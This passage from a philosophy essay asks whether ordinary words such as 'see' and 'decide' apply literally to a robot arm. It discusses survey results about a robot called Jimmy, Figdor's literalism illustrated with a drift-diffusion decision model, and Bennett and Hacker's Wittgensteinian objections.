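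The sample was small and the question was about thoughts and intentions, so the results don't settle what people believe about seeing. They do suggest that people who explain a robot's action by what it "wants" often don't believe that it wants anything. But someone who denies that robots have thoughts could still believe that a robot with a camera sees. The same questionnaire with "see" in place of "have thoughts and intentions" would test this fairly directly.

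### Flies that decide

Even if researchers found out what most people mean when they say a robot sees, philosophers would still disagree about whether a word such as "see" can apply to a new kind of thing without changing its meaning.

Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that it often can. Biologists write that fruit flies decide and that neurons anticipate rewards. On her view, which she calls literalism, these words refer to the same kinds of process as they do in people. Her main evidence is that scientists use the same mathematical models for both. One of these models describes decisions between two options. Evidence for each option builds up, with random noise, until the total reaches a limit on one side or the other. If the starting point is a distance a from each limit, the evidence favours the right option at an average rate v, and the noise is set at 1, then

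probability of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time to decide = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. With a set at 1 and a hard choice, for which v is 0.5, the decision is right 73 per cent of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. With an easy choice, for which v is 2, it is right 98 per cent of the time and takes 0.48. Psychologists had used the model for people since the 1970s. In 2014 researchers at Oxford reported that it also fitted fruit flies choosing between two strengths of a smell that they had learned to avoid. The flies took longer and made more mistakes when the two strengths were close.

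Figdor's examples are living things, but the robot arm could work the same way. An engineer could program it to add up camera frames until it had enough evidence that a cup was red and not orange. By her reasoning, there would be a good case that the arm literally decides which cup to pick up. Blindsight researchers calculate hits and false alarms, and this calculation works equally well for a camera, so one might similarly argue that the arm literally detects the cup.

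However, a shared model is not enough to show that the same word applies. The same two formulas describe a grain of pollen jiggling in a slow current between two walls, and the grain decides nothing. Figdor can answer that in the fly the quantities stand for evidence, and that reaching a limit leads the fly to act. Both points are also true of the arm but not of the pollen. But none of the quantities in the model stands for how anything looks or smells. If a felt quality is part of what "see" means, a model of choices can't show that the word applies to the arm.

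The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker take a much stricter view in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They follow Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a living human being, and what behaves like one, can be said to see or be blind. On their view, it makes no sense to say that a brain sees or decides, because only the whole person looks around, hesitates or screws up their eyes. Bennett and Hacker would say the same of the robot's camera and its cup-recognition program. The whole robot is a different case, since it turns its camera towards things and searches for a hidden cup. Whether this is enough like what animals do to count as seeing is partly a matter of degree.

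The surveys are a problem for this view. If "Jimmy saw the box" made no sense, we would expect people to reject it as they would reject the claim that the number 17 is tired. But in most versions more than half accepted it, even though Jimmy looks nothing like an animal. Bennett and Hacker could reply that answering a survey isn't the same as using a word competently in ordinary life, or that people were extending the word beyond its proper use. The second reply is risky because they criticise neuroscientists for departing from ordinary usage, and they would now have to correct ordinary speakers as well.

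### From the word to the robot

Even a perfect survey of what people mean by "see" would teach us nothing new about the robot on the workbench. If it showed that "see" just means using light to find out about things, the robot would literally see the cup, but all sides already agreed that the camera guides the arm. If it showed that seeing requires a felt quality, we would still have to find out whether the robot has one, and a survey could not settle that. Changing what we call something does not change the thing itself, as when English speakers stopped calling whales fish.

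People's denials that robots feel pain are no better as evidence about robots. The participants knew almost nothing about what went on inside Jimmy. Fiala and colleagues say it is practically a platitude in our culture that robots can't feel pain. The platitude may be true, but hearing people repeat it in a survey gives us no further reason to believe it.

The answers about Jimmy count against Harnad's claim that sensing is feeling, at least for seeing, if the claim is about what ordinary words mean, but they don't bear on it if he means that feeling is the important part of sensing, whatever people call it. Functionalists also can't use the average of 5.15 out of 7 to show that Jimmy has what people have when they see red, because respondents may have meant only that the robot could find the box.

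The surveys are more useful to anyone who describes robots to the public. A reader told that a robot sees a cup will probably expect it to find the cup, and it can. But most people think a simple robot can't feel pain, so a headline that says an electronic skin feels pain will suggest to many of them that engineers have built something that can suffer, though nobody has shown that they have.
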